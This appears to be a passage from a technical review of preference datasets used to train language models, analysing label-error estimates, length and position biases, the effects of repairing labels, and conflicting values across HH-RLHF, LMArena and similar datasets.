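The table shows how often a separate reward model scored the DPO-trained model's response above the SFT model's. The third column gives results for an earlier method by Leitian Tao and Yixuan Li, which trains the small judge differently and gives every pair the same weight.

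| Dataset and trained model | Original labels | Small judge, equal weights | Small judge, weighted by confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| HH-RLHF, OPT 13B | 56.9 | 56.7 | 61.3 |
| HH-RLHF, Qwen 2.5 14B | 78.8 | 81.4 | 80.6 |
| TL;DR, OPT 13B | 57.0 | 53.5 | 56.6 |
| TL;DR, Qwen 2.5 14B | 64.2 | 64.8 | 66.0 |
| UltraFeedback, OPT 13B | 61.3 | 63.4 | 63.1 |
| UltraFeedback, Qwen 2.5 14B | 78.1 | 78.3 | 80.1 |

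Weighted labels beat the original ones in five of the six rows, by 1.8 to 4.4 points. The paper calls the original labels human, but UltraFeedback's labels came from GPT-4. Each result comes from a single run.

Another test compared the weighted method with DPO trained on all the human labels, including the 30% used to train the judge. The weighted method scored higher on TL;DR with both models tested. On HH-RLHF, it scored higher with Qwen 2.5 7B (75.2 against 72.7) but lower with the smaller OPT 1.3B (69.9 against 71.9).

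The measure may not be reliable enough to show that small models judge better than people. On HH-RLHF, judges trained with the earlier method matched only about 52% of the human labels, which is close to guessing, yet Qwen 2.5 14B scored higher with that method than with human labels. Afzali and colleagues also fine-tuned each starting model on the responses that its own judge had chosen. If they then compared each trained model with its own starting point, a method could score well because it started from a worse model.

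The new judges matched 63% to 69% of the human labels on HH-RLHF and its two parts, about as often as Anthropic's researchers agreed with the crowdworkers. Like Anthropic's reward model, a small judge may be useful because it learns what many labels have in common and ignores some of their individual errors. The confidence weights then reduce the effect of the pairs where the judge's confidence is lowest.

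### Longer responses

*Explaining Length Bias in LLM-Based Preference Evaluations* (2024) examined 14 common preference datasets and found that chosen responses were generally longer than rejected ones. The difference can be small. *Preference learning in shades of gray* (2026) reports that chosen texts in HH-RLHF average 956 characters and rejected ones 940. These figures probably include the earlier conversation turns, which are the same for both, so the gap is somewhat larger as a share of the response alone.

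A longer response may deserve to win because it contains more useful information, but a reward model may learn to reward length itself. *Loose lips sink ships* (2023) reports a strong correlation between length and score when a reward model trained on HH-RLHF judged 4,000 responses. The correlation doesn't prove a bias, because the longer responses may have been better.

In a more convincing test, the TL;DR researchers had labelers improve summaries with small edits, then checked whether other people and the reward model preferred the improved versions. Across all the edits, people preferred the improved version 84.1% of the time and the 6.7-billion-parameter reward model 82.8%. When the edit shortened the summary, the figures fell to 76.4% for people and 62.6% for the reward model. The reward model had therefore learned a stronger preference for length than people showed.

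The language model then picked up the bias and learned to write longer summaries. Length explained about a third of its advantage over the SFT model of the same size. After a correction for length, people still preferred its summaries to the Reddit users' own about 65% of the time.

Reddit votes did worse on this test. *RLAIF vs. RLHF* also trained models on SHP, with both human and AI labels, but found no meaningful improvement over the SFT model after correcting for length.

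DPO can learn the same length bias without a reward model. It scores a response by summing over its tokens, so the same change to every token's score moves the total for a 200-token response twice as far as for a 100-token one. *Eliminating Biased Length Reliance of Direct Preference Optimization via Down-Sampled KL Divergence* (2024) reports training copies of Tülu 2 13B on different parts of UltraFeedback, split by the relative length of the two responses. The copies differed in training behavior and test results. Training on the full dataset looked much like training on the part where the chosen response was longer, which contains most of the pairs.

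In *Peering Through Preferences* (2023), neither people nor a language model gave longer responses higher scores. The researchers suggest that other studies found a bias toward longer responses because their experimental setups differed.

### The order and style of responses

Language models can also favor a response because of its place in the prompt. The Google researchers found this bias in PaLM 2, especially in the smaller versions. They therefore asked for each judgment twice, with the responses in opposite orders, and averaged the results. If the judge gives a response an 80% chance of being better when it comes first and 50% when it comes second, the label becomes 65%.

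A reward model isn't given the order in which the judge read the responses, so it can't learn the judge's bias toward the first one. If the order is random, that bias only adds errors to the labels. It does more harm if the dataset's makers always put the same model's response first, because the reward model can then learn to prefer that model's style.

Judges may also prefer text that resembles their own. GPT-4 gave its own responses the highest average score in UltraFeedback, but this doesn't show self-preference, because GPT-4 was probably the best model in the pool. Each prompt had responses from four of the 17 models, so probably only about a quarter of the prompts included one from GPT-4. If GPT-4 did overrate itself, a model trained on pairs containing its responses would learn to imitate its style, and would then score higher on benchmarks that use GPT-4 as the judge.

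Cui and colleagues provide one indirect check by comparing the responses of a model they trained on UltraFeedback with those of older OpenAI models. Their model won 67.3% of the comparisons when GPT-4 judged, 76.1% when Anthropic's Claude 3 Sonnet judged and 64.3% when people judged. The lower win rate with GPT-4 than with Claude could mean that GPT-4 favored OpenAI's style, but the win rate was lowest with human judges.

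## How many labels are wrong, and how much harm do they do?

Published estimates of label noise, the share of pairs in which the worse response is marked as preferred, range from 1.4% to 48%. They vary mostly because researchers count different things. For HH-RLHF, the most direct estimates are that 15 to 20% of labels are wrong, though an auditor with a stricter standard for calling a label wrong would find fewer. Random errors at that rate weaken the preferences a reward model learns but rarely reverse them. Errors that all favor the same kind of response are more dangerous, because more data reinforces them.

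### The estimates and their standards

Nobody can look up the true preference behind a label, so every estimate compares the labels with something else:

- Pan, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Optimal Transport for LLM Reward Modeling from Noisy Preference*, used Cleanlab, an open-source tool that searches a dataset for implausible labels.
- Djuhera and colleagues compared the labels with the scores of FsfairX, a separate reward model.
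- Xu, Chakraborty and colleagues (2025), in *RLTHF*, trained a reward model on a dataset's own labels and counted the pairs that it still ranked the other way.
- Song, Watson and colleagues (2026), in *First-Order In-Context Shapley*, a Google study, had the language model Gemini 3.1 Pro decide whether labels were objectively wrong.

| Dataset | Share counted as wrong | Standard |
|---|---|---|
| SHP | 47.8% | Cleanlab |
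| HH-RLHF | 39.0% | Cleanlab |
| HH-RLHF | 25% | Reward model trained on the same labels |
| HH-RLHF, test split | 18.4% | Gemini, random pairs |
| HH-RLHF, training split | 14.9% and 19.7% | Gemini, two random samples |
| TL;DR | 20% | Reward model trained on the same labels |
| Tülu 3 mixture, ORPO mix, UltraFeedback, HelpSteer2 | 20–30% each | Separate reward model |
| UltraFeedback | 6.1% | Cleanlab |
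| HelpSteer | 3.6% | Cleanlab |
| PKU-SafeRLHF | 1.4% | Cleanlab |

UltraFeedback's error rate is 6% by one standard and 20 to 30% by another. None of these studies applied the same pairwise standard to both UltraFeedback and HH-RLHF, so the table can't show which has more accurate labels.

### Why a flagged response is not a reversed pair

Cleanlab compares each label with the prediction of a classifier that has not seen that example. It flags the label if the classifier is confident enough in a different one. Pan, Yang and colleagues ran it on single responses, not pairs. For HelpSteer, UltraFeedback and PKU-SafeRLHF, they split the responses into high and low using a numerical score from the dataset.

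The paper does not explain how responses in HH-RLHF and SHP were labeled good or bad. But HH-RLHF records only which response in each pair won, and the paper's count of 321,600 samples is exactly twice the number of training pairs (160,800). Every chosen response was probably labeled good and every rejected one bad.

Such labels would be hard to predict even if every preference were right. The rejected answer about garlic and colds was reasonable but slightly worse than the chosen one, while the rejected answer about malaria was little more than "I don't know," yet both would be labeled bad. A classifier that is given one response at a time has no information about the quality of the other, so its predictions will often disagree with correct labels.

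The high figures also can't be shares of randomly reversed pairs. If 39% of HH-RLHF's labels were random errors, even a perfect reward model would match only 61% of the labels. Song and colleagues trained a model on HH-RLHF that matched 68% of the test labels. For SHP the maximum would be 52%, but Cui and colleagues' reward models matched about 74% of the labels in an SHP test set.

The 1.4% figure for PKU-SafeRLHF is misleading in the other direction. It is based on ratings of how severe the harm in a response was, which is often plain from the response alone. The figure therefore does not measure whether the dataset's preference labels are right.

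### When a reward model disagrees

Djuhera and colleagues compared the FsfairX scores of the two responses in each pair. In four of their datasets, the chosen response scored higher in only 70 to 80% of pairs. They treat the rest as misaligned, but some of those disagreements must be FsfairX's mistakes.

Suppose a share $e$ of the labels is wrong, the reward model is wrong on a share $m$ of the pairs, and the two kinds of error are independent. The label and the reward model disagree when exactly one of them is wrong, so the share of disagreements is

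$$d = e(1-m) + m(1-e), \qquad\text{which gives}\qquad e = \frac{d-m}{1-2m}$$

With disagreement on 25% of pairs, the implied share of wrong labels depends heavily on how good the reward model is:

| Reward model's error rate | Implied share of wrong labels |
|---|---|
| 0% | 25% |
| 10% | 19% |
| 15% | 14% |
| 20% | 8% |
| 25% | 0% |

Djuhera and colleagues got similar results with a second reward model, so the results are less likely to come from a quirk of FsfairX. But two reward models can share weaknesses.

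Many of the disputed pairs may also have no clear winner. In HelpSteer2, the differences between the two responses' FsfairX scores cluster around zero, so small scoring errors can reverse their order. Some UltraFeedback pairs have tied scores, so the choice between the two responses was arbitrary. FsfairX scores conflicted less often with the labels in Code-Preference-Pairs, where the rejected programs contain deliberate bugs.

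Xu and colleagues trained a separate reward model on each dataset, then used it to check the same labels it was trained on. This method misses mistakes that the judges make consistently, because the reward model learns them too. For example, if most of HH-RLHF's crowdworkers preferred responses with web links without noticing that the links were broken, the reward model would learn the same preference, and the method would reverse the label of a worker who had checked the links.

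Another reason not to read 25% as an error rate is that people can prefer different responses without anyone being mistaken. The Bradley-Terry formula treats each label as a random choice between two responses, with a probability for each. If 80% of people prefer one response, a fifth of single labels will favor the other. A reward model that has learned the majority's view will disagree with all of those labels.

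### Audits by language models

Another way to find errors is to have a strong language model compare the responses in each pair. Liu, Yi and colleagues (2024), in *Elephant in the Room*, had GPT-4 choose the better response in each HH-RLHF pair four times, ignoring the original label. If it made the same choice at least three times, they accepted that choice, even where it contradicted the label. If its choices split two and two, they removed the pair as vague. They also removed pairs with a toxic chosen response, two identical responses or an empty response, and called the resulting dataset CHH-RLHF.

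This sorting separates wrong labels from pairs that have no right label, which a single error rate combines. But the cleaned labels are GPT-4's preferences. When the researchers tested ten reward models on them, the two Starling models scored highest, and the larger one reached 80% on the mixed test set. The Starling models were trained on Nectar, whose labels also come from GPT-4, so part of their lead may come from having learned GPT-4's preferences.

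Song and colleagues used a stricter standard in their 2026 audit. They instructed Gemini to flag a label only if it was objectively wrong, not if the choice was a toss-up or a matter of taste. They showed Gemini each pair beside another with a similar prompt so that it could compare their labels.

One pair in the test split is clearly mislabeled. A user who has been drinking asks whether it's safe to drive. The rejected response advises against driving and suggests a bus or an Uber, while the chosen response suggests trying to drive as a test. Some such errors may come from red-teaming workers who forgot that they had to pick the *more* harmful response.

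The training split also had errors unrelated to safety. Workers had chosen responses that contained invented facts, broke off mid-sentence, or asked needless questions when the other response simply helped.

Gemini judged 14.9% of 1,490 random training pairs to be wrong, 19.7% of another 350, and 18.4% of the random pairs from the test split. When it judged 99 training pairs a second time, it gave the same verdict on 90. In the sample of 350, it judged the first pair wrong about as often as the other one, so the order probably had little effect.

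The total would have been different with another model as the auditor. Song and colleagues had Llama 4 Maverick and Claude Opus 4.8 judge the same 448 comparisons from the test split, all involving pairs that an automatic filter had marked as suspicious. Gemini found a wrong label in 38% of the comparisons, Llama in 35% and Claude in 25%. Any two of the models agreed on 60 to 68% of the comparisons, and all three agreed on 48%. If agreement here means only whether there was a wrong label, two models finding wrong labels independently at those rates would have agreed on 53 to 57%.

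Gemini flagged 191 labels in these comparisons as wrong, but all three models agreed on only 38, about a fifth of them. If the same fraction held for random pairs, all three would flag about 4% of labels as wrong. This is only a rough guide, because suspicious pairs may be harder to judge than random ones, but it shows how much the estimate depends on how strict the auditor is.

The instructions also ranked harmlessness above helpfulness, while workers on Anthropic's helpfulness task had to pick the more helpful response. Some of the "wrong" labels may therefore reflect different priorities.

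The researchers also had three smaller models choose between the responses. The models' choices differed from the human label on about 37% of the whole test split, 73 to 83% of the errors that Gemini had confirmed, and 87 to 95% of those that all three auditors had confirmed. But they also differed on 53 to 61% of the suspicious labels that Gemini had cleared. Language models seem to judge these pairs similarly to one another and differently from the crowdworkers, so agreement among models doesn't prove that the workers were wrong.

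### What random errors do

Let $q$ be the probability that a judge prefers response A to response B, and suppose that each label is then reversed at random with probability $p$. A label for A can now come about in two ways. Either the judge preferred A and the label survived, or the judge preferred B and the label was reversed. The new probability of a label for A is

$$q' = q(1-p) + (1-q)p$$

Subtracting one half from both sides and collecting terms gives

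$$q' - \tfrac{1}{2} = (1-2p)\left(q - \tfrac{1}{2}\right)$$

Random errors therefore multiply the preference's distance from an even split by $1-2p$. As long as $p$ is below one half, this factor is positive and the better response still gets most of the labels. If $q$ is 0.80 and 30% of labels are reversed, $q'$ is 0.62. At the 15 to 20% error rate that Gemini found in HH-RLHF, $q'$ would be between 0.68 and 0.71.

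The noisy labels still rank the two responses in the same order, but they shrink the gap between their scores. A reward model would learn a gap of 1.39 from the original labels and 0.49 from the noisy ones. Large gaps shrink the most. With 30% of labels reversed, even a response that everybody prefers wins only 70% of the labels, so no gap can exceed 0.85. As a result, a response that is clearly better and one that is overwhelmingly better end up with similar scores.

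Label noise also makes the reward model underconfident. It gives the better response a 62% chance of winning, which is accurate for the noisy labels but too low for the judges' real preferences. Measuring accuracy doesn't reveal the problem, but under PPO the smaller gaps between rewards make the language model change less during training, unless the developer also lowers the penalty for drifting from the original model.

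Errors also use up data. The number of labels needed to tell a preference from an even split is proportional to

$$\frac{q(1-q)}{\left(q-\tfrac{1}{2}\right)^2}$$

Suppose each label has an 80% chance of favoring the better of two responses. If 30% of labels are then reversed at random, that chance falls to 62%, and it takes about nine times as many labels to establish the same preference. At an error rate of 15 to 20%, it takes between 2.6 and 3.8 times as many. A dataset with many similar pairs can make up for these errors more easily than a small, varied one, because more of its labels bear on the same preference.

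Shen and colleagues tested the effect of wrong labels in 2024 by reversing a random share of the training labels in their four datasets. With 30% reversed, the reward models kept 79 to 95% of their accuracy, depending on the dataset and the model.

This overstates the models' robustness, because a reward model that guesses still scores 50%. A model that falls from 63% accuracy to 50% has kept 79% of its original accuracy but is no better than guessing. A fall from 70% to 66.5% preserves 95% of the original accuracy but removes about a sixth of the model's advantage over guessing. The best cases in the experiment fit the formula well. In the worst cases, the models could have lost almost everything they learned, if their original accuracy was low.

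Pan, Yang and colleagues also reversed labels at random in HelpSteer, UltraFeedback and PKU-SafeRLHF, and the damage again depended on the dataset. They measured how much of the variation in the correct labels a reward model could explain. When they trained the model with their own noise-resistant method, raising the error rate from 5% to 20% lowered this share from 38% to 31% on HelpSteer, but only from 47% to 46% on UltraFeedback and from 79% to 77% on PKU-SafeRLHF.

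One method compares each label with the predictions for similar responses and leaves out the labels that fit worst. With 20% of labels reversed, reward models trained this way explained 31% of the variation on HelpSteer, compared with 9% for ordinary training. These models scored single responses and used a small network on top of a frozen language model, so the exact figures may not carry over to ordinary training on pairs of responses.

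The gains were smaller after reinforcement learning. The team trained Qwen 2.5 7B and Llama 2 7B on scores from reward models for PKU-SafeRLHF, then tested whether the two language models refused harmful requests. On three safety tests, replacing the ordinary reward model with the noise-resistant one raised the share of safe responses by 1.8 to 5.1 percentage points for Qwen and by 1.2 to 3.6 for Llama. The comparison included no model trained on clean labels, so it measures how much the noise-resistant reward model helped rather than the full harm of the label errors.

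### Errors that favor one side

The argument above assumes that every label has the same chance of being reversed. Suppose instead that a label for A is reversed with probability $a$ and a label for B with probability $b$. Then

$$q' = (1-a)q + b(1-q)$$

and nothing guarantees that the better response still wins.

Suppose response A is short and accurate, response B is long and contains a mistake, and careful judges would prefer A 70% of the time. Hurried judges pick B in 40% of the cases where they would otherwise have preferred A, because B looks more thorough, and they never make the opposite error. This changes 28% of the labels and reduces A's share to 42%, so most labels now favor B. If the same number of labels had been flipped at random, A would still have won 59%.

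More data doesn't fix this, because a thousand similar pairs would strengthen the reward model's bias toward long answers. The problem can also exist in a dataset with a low overall error rate if the errors are concentrated in one kind of pair. For example, if judges are wrong about nearly every medical question but few prompts concern medicine, the average error rate will be low, but the model will still learn bad medical judgment.

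Some known faults in public datasets are of this kind. TL;DR's labels favor longer summaries, and UltraFeedback mistakenly gave top scores to some bad responses.

There is some evidence that HH-RLHF's errors are not purely random either. Song and colleagues calculated the change that each pair alone would make to a model halfway through DPO training. The changes from errors that Gemini had confirmed were 76 times as similar to one another as the changes from ordinary pairs, though still only slightly similar. Some of this similarity is expected, because training on any pair whose label contradicts the model's ranking works against what the model has already learned.

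### What happens after the labels are repaired

The most direct way to measure the harm is to correct the labels and train again. Xu and colleagues did this by reversing every label that their reward model contradicted, about 40,000 in HH-RLHF and 19,000 in TL;DR. They trained a 3-billion-parameter Qwen 2.5 model with DPO on each version of the data, and had Claude 3.5 Sonnet compare each trained model's responses with the SFT model's on 4,000 test prompts.

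| Labels | HH-RLHF: win rate | TL;DR: win rate |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 51.0% | 59.4% |
| A quarter or a fifth reversed | 55.7% | 60.2% |

The gain on HH-RLHF is too large to be explained by the random choice of test prompts, but the gain on TL;DR could easily be. This fits with OpenAI having trained and checked its labelers for TL;DR much more closely than Anthropic did for HH-RLHF.

The researchers conclude that the reversals corrected more labels than they spoiled. That is plausible, but reversing every minority label turns an 80% preference into a unanimous one, which makes DPO move the model further in the same direction. This effect could also explain the result, so the original labels might have given a similar one with a weaker penalty on drifting from the SFT model.

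In Xu and colleagues' main method, people check only the labels most likely to be wrong. GPT-4o labels the dataset, a reward model is trained on those labels and used to identify doubtful pairs, and people correct the labels on those pairs. After several rounds, the reward model relabels the whole dataset. With human labels for only 6% of HH-RLHF, the model trained this way won 58.1% of comparisons with the SFT model, a higher rate than the model trained on the full set of reversed labels.

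However, no new people took part. The "human" corrections came from the dataset with its reversed labels, which another reward model had helped produce. That reward model's choices are probably easier to predict than real people's, so the method may need more than 6% in practice.

Liu, Yi and colleagues' study offers indirect evidence that accurate labels matter. Among four reward models with about 7 billion parameters each, those that agreed more often with the cleaned mixed test set also led to better results on it after PPO. But the four were trained on different data, and the study measured success by a reward model's scores, so label errors may not explain the difference.

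Song and colleagues made much smaller and more selective repairs. To find suspicious labels, they matched each HH-RLHF pair with 15 others that had similar prompts. They measured the probability that a 9-billion-parameter Qwen 3.5 model assigned to the human label, first without examples and then with each of the 15 as an example. They marked a pair as suspicious if the examples made its label much less likely, or if the label was very unlikely at first and the examples made it more likely.

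This method picked out 8,500 pairs, about 5% of the training split, and Gemini judged 32% of them to be mislabeled, compared with 15% of random pairs. Many of these labels looked normal in isolation, and filters that score each pair separately missed over 99% of them. Looking for pairs with a high loss was slightly better at ranking the errors, but that requires training on the dataset first.

Gemini confirmed 3,873 wrong labels, including those in the similar pairs. The researchers then trained the Qwen model with DPO on several versions of the dataset. The table shows how often the trained model scored the chosen response above the rejected one. The last column covers the 142 test pairs whose labels Gemini had reversed.

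| Training data | Pairs | Original test labels | Repaired test labels | Reversed test pairs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 160,490 | 68.45% | 69.18% | 69.01% |
| Confirmed errors deleted | 156,660 | 68.76% | 69.57% | 71.83% |
| Confirmed errors reversed or deleted, run 1 | 159,516 | 68.55% | 69.48% | 72.54% |
| Confirmed errors reversed or deleted, run 2 | 159,516 | 68.96% | 69.77% | 70.42% |
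| All suspicious pairs deleted | 152,146 | 68.79% | 69.71% | 72.54% |

Every repair helped a little. On the original test labels, the two runs with the same repaired data differ by 0.41 points, almost as much as the largest gain over the unrepaired data (0.51). The gains in the last column are larger, but that column covers only 142 pairs, and the largest gain amounts to five of them.

A second experiment repeated the last fifth of training five times with the original labels and five times with the repaired ones. Every run with repaired labels scored higher on the reversed test pairs than every run with the original labels, by an average of 3.6 points. The difference was 0.15 points on the whole test split with repaired labels.

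Deleting every suspicious pair worked about as well as having Gemini sort the right labels from the wrong ones, even though most of the deleted labels were probably correct. The deletion result also can't be due to the model learning Gemini's preferences from the training labels, because deletion used none of Gemini's judgments. Learning those preferences could explain the result of training on Gemini's repairs, since Gemini repaired both the training and the test labels.

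These small gains don't show that HH-RLHF's errors are harmless. If 15% of the training labels are wrong, that is about 24,000 errors, and the repairs dealt with only a sixth of them. The experiment also measured only how well the model ranked existing responses, not whether it wrote better ones.

The training records suggest why the remaining errors did limited damage. Near the end of a single pass through the original data, the model's preferences matched 71% of ordinary labels but only 41% of the confirmed errors. Although it was trained on these errors, it had mostly learned the opposite from other pairs. More passes would give the model more opportunity to memorize individual errors. Ivison and colleagues used three passes in their comparison of datasets.

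Replacing every label can have a larger effect, as it did when PaLM 2 relabeled the harmless part of HH-RLHF.

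## Do the datasets teach different values?

The datasets teach different values on some questions, most clearly on whether a model should refuse a request. Visitors to Chatbot Arena (later renamed LMArena) tend to vote against refusals, while the labels in HH-RLHF and PKU-SafeRLHF favor refusing harmful requests. The commonly used datasets teach much less about political and moral questions, because the two responses in a pair usually take similar positions.

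A label can accurately record a judge's preference and still teach the model something its developer doesn't want, so correcting label errors doesn't settle which values the model learns.

### Finding preferences nobody thought to look for

Researchers usually pick a trait in advance, such as length or flattery, and measure whether judges favor it. They can easily miss traits that nobody suspected. Movva and colleagues built a method that finds the traits in the data itself, and applied it to seven datasets: HH-RLHF, PKU-SafeRLHF, the Tülu 3 mixture, Reddit comments from SHP-2, two recent releases of LMArena votes, PRISM and a newer dataset called Community Alignment. The method has three steps:

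1. An embedding model turns each response into 1,536 numbers that represent its meaning, and the researchers subtract one response's numbers from the other's. A *sparse autoencoder*, a small neural network, then learns to rebuild these differences from 32 features, using only about four per pair. With so few available at a time, each feature tends to capture one recurring difference, such as emojis in one response and none in the other.
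2. GPT-5 reads five pairs in which a feature is strong and describes the difference in words. A smaller model applies the description to 300 other pairs, and the researchers drop the feature if the results don't match. On average, about 20 of the 32 features survived.
3. A regression estimates whether judges prefer responses with the feature when both responses are equally long.

The regression is

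$$P(A \succ B) = \sigma(\alpha + \beta z + \gamma \ell)$$

Here $z$ is how much more strongly response A shows the feature than response B does, $\ell$ is the difference in their word counts, and $\alpha$, $\beta$ and $\gamma$ are fitted constants. Without the length term, a feature like "gives detailed explanations" could look popular only because judges like long answers.

The researchers report each effect as a change in win rate. On LMArena, refusing lowers the win rate by 31 points. The researchers put the two responses in random order, so the cases where the first response refuses mirror those where the second does. This means a response that refuses wins about 34.5% of the time, and the other response wins about 65.5%.

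Some Community Alignment annotators also explained their choices in writing, but the method never used these explanations. In a sample of 5,000 pairs, 60% of the explanations matched at least one feature active in the corresponding pair, compared with 33% for randomly chosen inactive features.

### What a dataset can measure

The first two steps don't use the labels. They show how a dataset's paired responses differ, and therefore which preferences the dataset can measure. The third step shows which preferences the judges expressed.

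PRISM and Community Alignment show why the first question matters. Both gave people the same instructions for starting conversations about their values. PRISM took its responses from 21 language models, sampled separately. On subjects such as abortion, these responses differ mostly in tone and in whether they engage with the question. Community Alignment had one model write four responses meant to express different values. Its responses are fairly consistent in style but differ in content, such as whether they stress social justice or personal well-being.

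PRISM's labels can therefore show whether people want a model to discuss abortion, but they contain much less information about which moral outlook people favor. *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture* (2025), which introduced Community Alignment, argues that a model can't learn certain preferences from data collected in the usual ways.

Training experiments support this. In *Value Drifts*, Bhatia, Nayak and colleagues (2025) asked models 550 questions on 11 topics, such as immigration and abortion, and had GPT-4o classify each answer as supporting, neutral or opposing. Supervised fine-tuning changed the models' positions quickly. For instance, training on real conversations with ChatGPT raised one Llama 3 model's share of neutral answers about immigration by 38 percentage points.

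Further training on UltraFeedback or HH-RLHF changed the positions much less. With DPO on UltraFeedback, no share moved by more than 13 points on the three topics with figures in the paper's main text. The researchers call the changes minimal, which slightly understates them, since PPO raised support on climate change by 20 points. They say the changes were small because the paired responses often differed in style or tone but not in position.

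To test this explanation, the researchers made new pairs for 9,453 prompts, with one response supporting a position and the other opposing it. DPO on these pairs raised the Llama model's support for immigration by 53 points when the supporting responses were labeled as preferred, and raised its opposition by 46 points when the labels were reversed. DPO can therefore change a model's political positions if the responses in each pair take different positions. PPO moved the same model by 8 points or less, probably because it penalizes drifting from the SFT model.

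### Where the judges conflict

Judges in most of the seven datasets preferred direct answers and structured formatting. In Community Alignment, writing in paragraphs instead of lists lowered a response's win rate by 48 points. Most other preferences were specific to one dataset, and some of them conflict:

| Dataset | What the response does | Change in win rate (points) |
|---|---|---|
| LMArena | Refuses the request | −31 |
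| LMArena | Avoids sexual or intimate role-play | −14 |
| HH-RLHF | Engages with violent or illegal requests instead of refusing | −14 |
| PKU-SafeRLHF | Fulfills a harmful request instead of refusing | −34 |
| Tülu 3 mixture | Fulfills a request that violates content guidelines | +10 |
| PRISM | Won't give an opinion on a controversial topic | −14 |
| Reddit | Uses informal language or slang | +7 |
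| HH-RLHF | Keeps a neutral tone without profanity | +14 |
| PRISM | Keeps a neutral, formal tone | +9 |

Each dataset has its own features, so the rows are not exact opposites. For a fairer comparison, Movva and colleagues had a language model check 10,000 pairs from each dataset for the same general features, and the conflicts remained. Flippant jokes raised the win rate on Reddit and LMArena but lowered it in HH-RLHF. Critical answers that stressed the harms of something did better on Reddit and worse in Community Alignment.

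These differences could arise even if the judges hold the same values. HH-RLHF's red-teaming workers had to identify the more harmful response, so their labels favor refusals by design. LMArena's visitors have no such instructions and write their own prompts, so somebody who asks for an erotic story already wants one. The same person might well have labeled pairs differently for HH-RLHF.

Annotators can also disfavor a feature because it doesn't fit the prompts. In Community Alignment, mentioning environmental sustainability lowered the win rate by 34 points, although 75% of the annotators described themselves as politically center or left. When Movva and colleagues read the pairs, they found that sustainability was usually irrelevant to the question. For example, one user wanted ideas for formal outfits, and the rejected response recommended renting or thrift shopping. A reward model trained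 on these labels might still learn to penalize mentions of sustainability even when they are relevant.

HH-RLHF carries a similar risk. In that dataset, expressing uncertainty or deflecting the question lowered a response's win rate by 14 points. The workers may have been right to prefer a useful answer to a vague one, but a model trained on their choices could learn never to admit that it is unsure.

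Annotators within one dataset disagree too. In Community Alignment, lists were far more popular than paragraphs, but an estimated 18% of annotators preferred paragraphs. Opinions on mentioning sustainability varied with the annotators' politics and country. A single reward model trained on all the labels averages over these groups.

### Reversing a thousand votes

Movva and colleagues used the refusal feature to change what a model learns from LMArena. They reversed the votes on up to 1,000 of the pairs where the feature was strongest, in which one response typically refused an unsafe request and the other fulfilled it. They then trained a 3-billion-parameter reward model on each version of the data and tested it on Malik and colleagues' *RewardBench 2*.

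The paper's summary reports a safety gain of 37 percentage points, written as "37%". Accuracy on the safety questions rose from 8.9% to 46.2%. The original reward model scored far below the 25% expected from guessing because it had learned to rank safe responses below unsafe ones. After the change, it still got more than half of the safety questions wrong. Its accuracy in the other categories, such as mathematics and instruction following, did not change significantly.

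This is a large effect for so few votes, since the two LMArena releases contain about 240,000 before filtering. It also helps explain why language models trained on Chatbot Arena votes became less safe in Ivison and colleagues' comparison. However, Movva and colleagues trained only reward models on the reversed votes, so their results don't show how much safer a language model would become.

The voters presumably preferred the responses they picked, so the reversed votes weren't mistakes in the way that many of HH-RLHF's mislabeled pairs were. A developer who reverses these votes replaces the voters' judgment with a different one. Few people would object to that for dangerous instructions, but it is more debatable for fiction, which makes up several of the paper's examples.

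The refusal feature probably also picks up milder reluctance, since it is active in 16% of LMArena pairs but a language model found explicit refusals in only 8.8%. Refusals don't fully explain the voters' preference for risky content, because voters still preferred sexual content after the researchers removed every pair with an explicit refusal.

The same 1,000 votes affect LMArena's public ranking of language models. Reversing those votes moved 16 of 30 models by at least 50 points on the site's Elo scale, a rating system borrowed from chess. Claude 3.5 Sonnet gained 112 points and passed Gemini 1.5 Pro.

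### How far to trust the features

The method finds correlations, so if judges prefer responses with headings, they may like the headings themselves or the better organization that tends to come with them. Movva and colleagues point out that this distinction matters less for training than for understanding people, since a model can learn to produce headings in either case.

They also removed questions with objectively correct answers, such as mathematics and coding problems, because embeddings are unlikely to capture whether an answer is right. Their results for the Tülu 3 mixture therefore leave out much of what that dataset was built to teach.

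The features explain only part of the judges' choices. On a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect, the features scored an average of 0.67 at predicting the labels across five of the datasets, compared with 0.77 for a fine-tuned reward model. The features achieved 93% of the reward model's improvement over guessing on LMArena, but only 30% on HH-RLHF.

HH-RLHF's figure is probably low partly because the method ignores the prompts. The features treat a refusal to help with a burglary the same as a refusal to give a recipe, though only the first is a good answer. When the researchers let a related predictor combine information from the prompt and the response, its score on HH-RLHF rose from 0.647 to 0.674. The effects listed for HH-RLHF are therefore averages over different situations, and the real preference against helping with crimes may be stronger than 14 points.

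*Anatomy of Post-Training* (Bhalla, Loeffler and colleagues, 2026) later tested whether models learn the preferences that such features reveal. The researchers studied Dolci, a dataset of about 260,000 preference pairs used to train the OLMo models, with a different kind of sparse autoencoder, one applied to a language model's internal activity. They used the differences between chosen and rejected responses to predict how Llama 3.1 8B would change after DPO, then trained it. The predictions explained about 90% of the variation in how much groups of features changed, but only 58% for changes on particular kinds of prompt.

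The features showed that some pairs in Dolci reward compliance with unsafe requests, and the model was indeed less safe after DPO than before it. *Where Does Olmo Get Its Values?*, by Sun, Conmy and Engels, found the same pattern in Olmo 3 7B, where safety-related values became stronger during supervised fine-tuning and weaker during DPO. Goodfire, an interpretability company, reports in its write-up *predictive data debugging* that DPO on the Tülu 3 mixture also made a model more willing to answer certain harmful requests. This fits Movva and colleagues' results, in which such answers had a 10-point advantage. The Tülu 3 mixture gave the best results in the five-dataset comparison, but none of the benchmarks tested safety.

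### What happens when datasets are mixed

Developers often train a model on several datasets at once. Movva and colleagues warn that conflicting preferences may then cancel out or affect the model in unexpected ways, though they didn't train any models on mixtures of datasets.

The Bradley-Terry formula shows how preferences could cancel out when datasets are mixed. Suppose a developer combines equal numbers of relevant pairs from LMArena and HH-RLHF, and that "refuses" and "engages" are exact opposites. Refusals win 34.5% of the time in the LMArena pairs and 57% in the HH-RLHF pairs, or about 46% overall. A reward model would score refusals 0.64 lower than the alternative if trained on LMArena alone, and 0.28 higher if trained on HH-RLHF alone. Trained on both, it would score them 0.17 lower, which is close to indifference and matches neither group of judges' preferences.

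That result assumes the reward model can't distinguish the two kinds of pair. If one dataset's prompts are requests for erotic fiction and the other's are questions about how to hurt somebody, the model can learn to score compliance higher for the first and refusal higher for the second. Contradictory labels are therefore most harmful when the prompts are similar.

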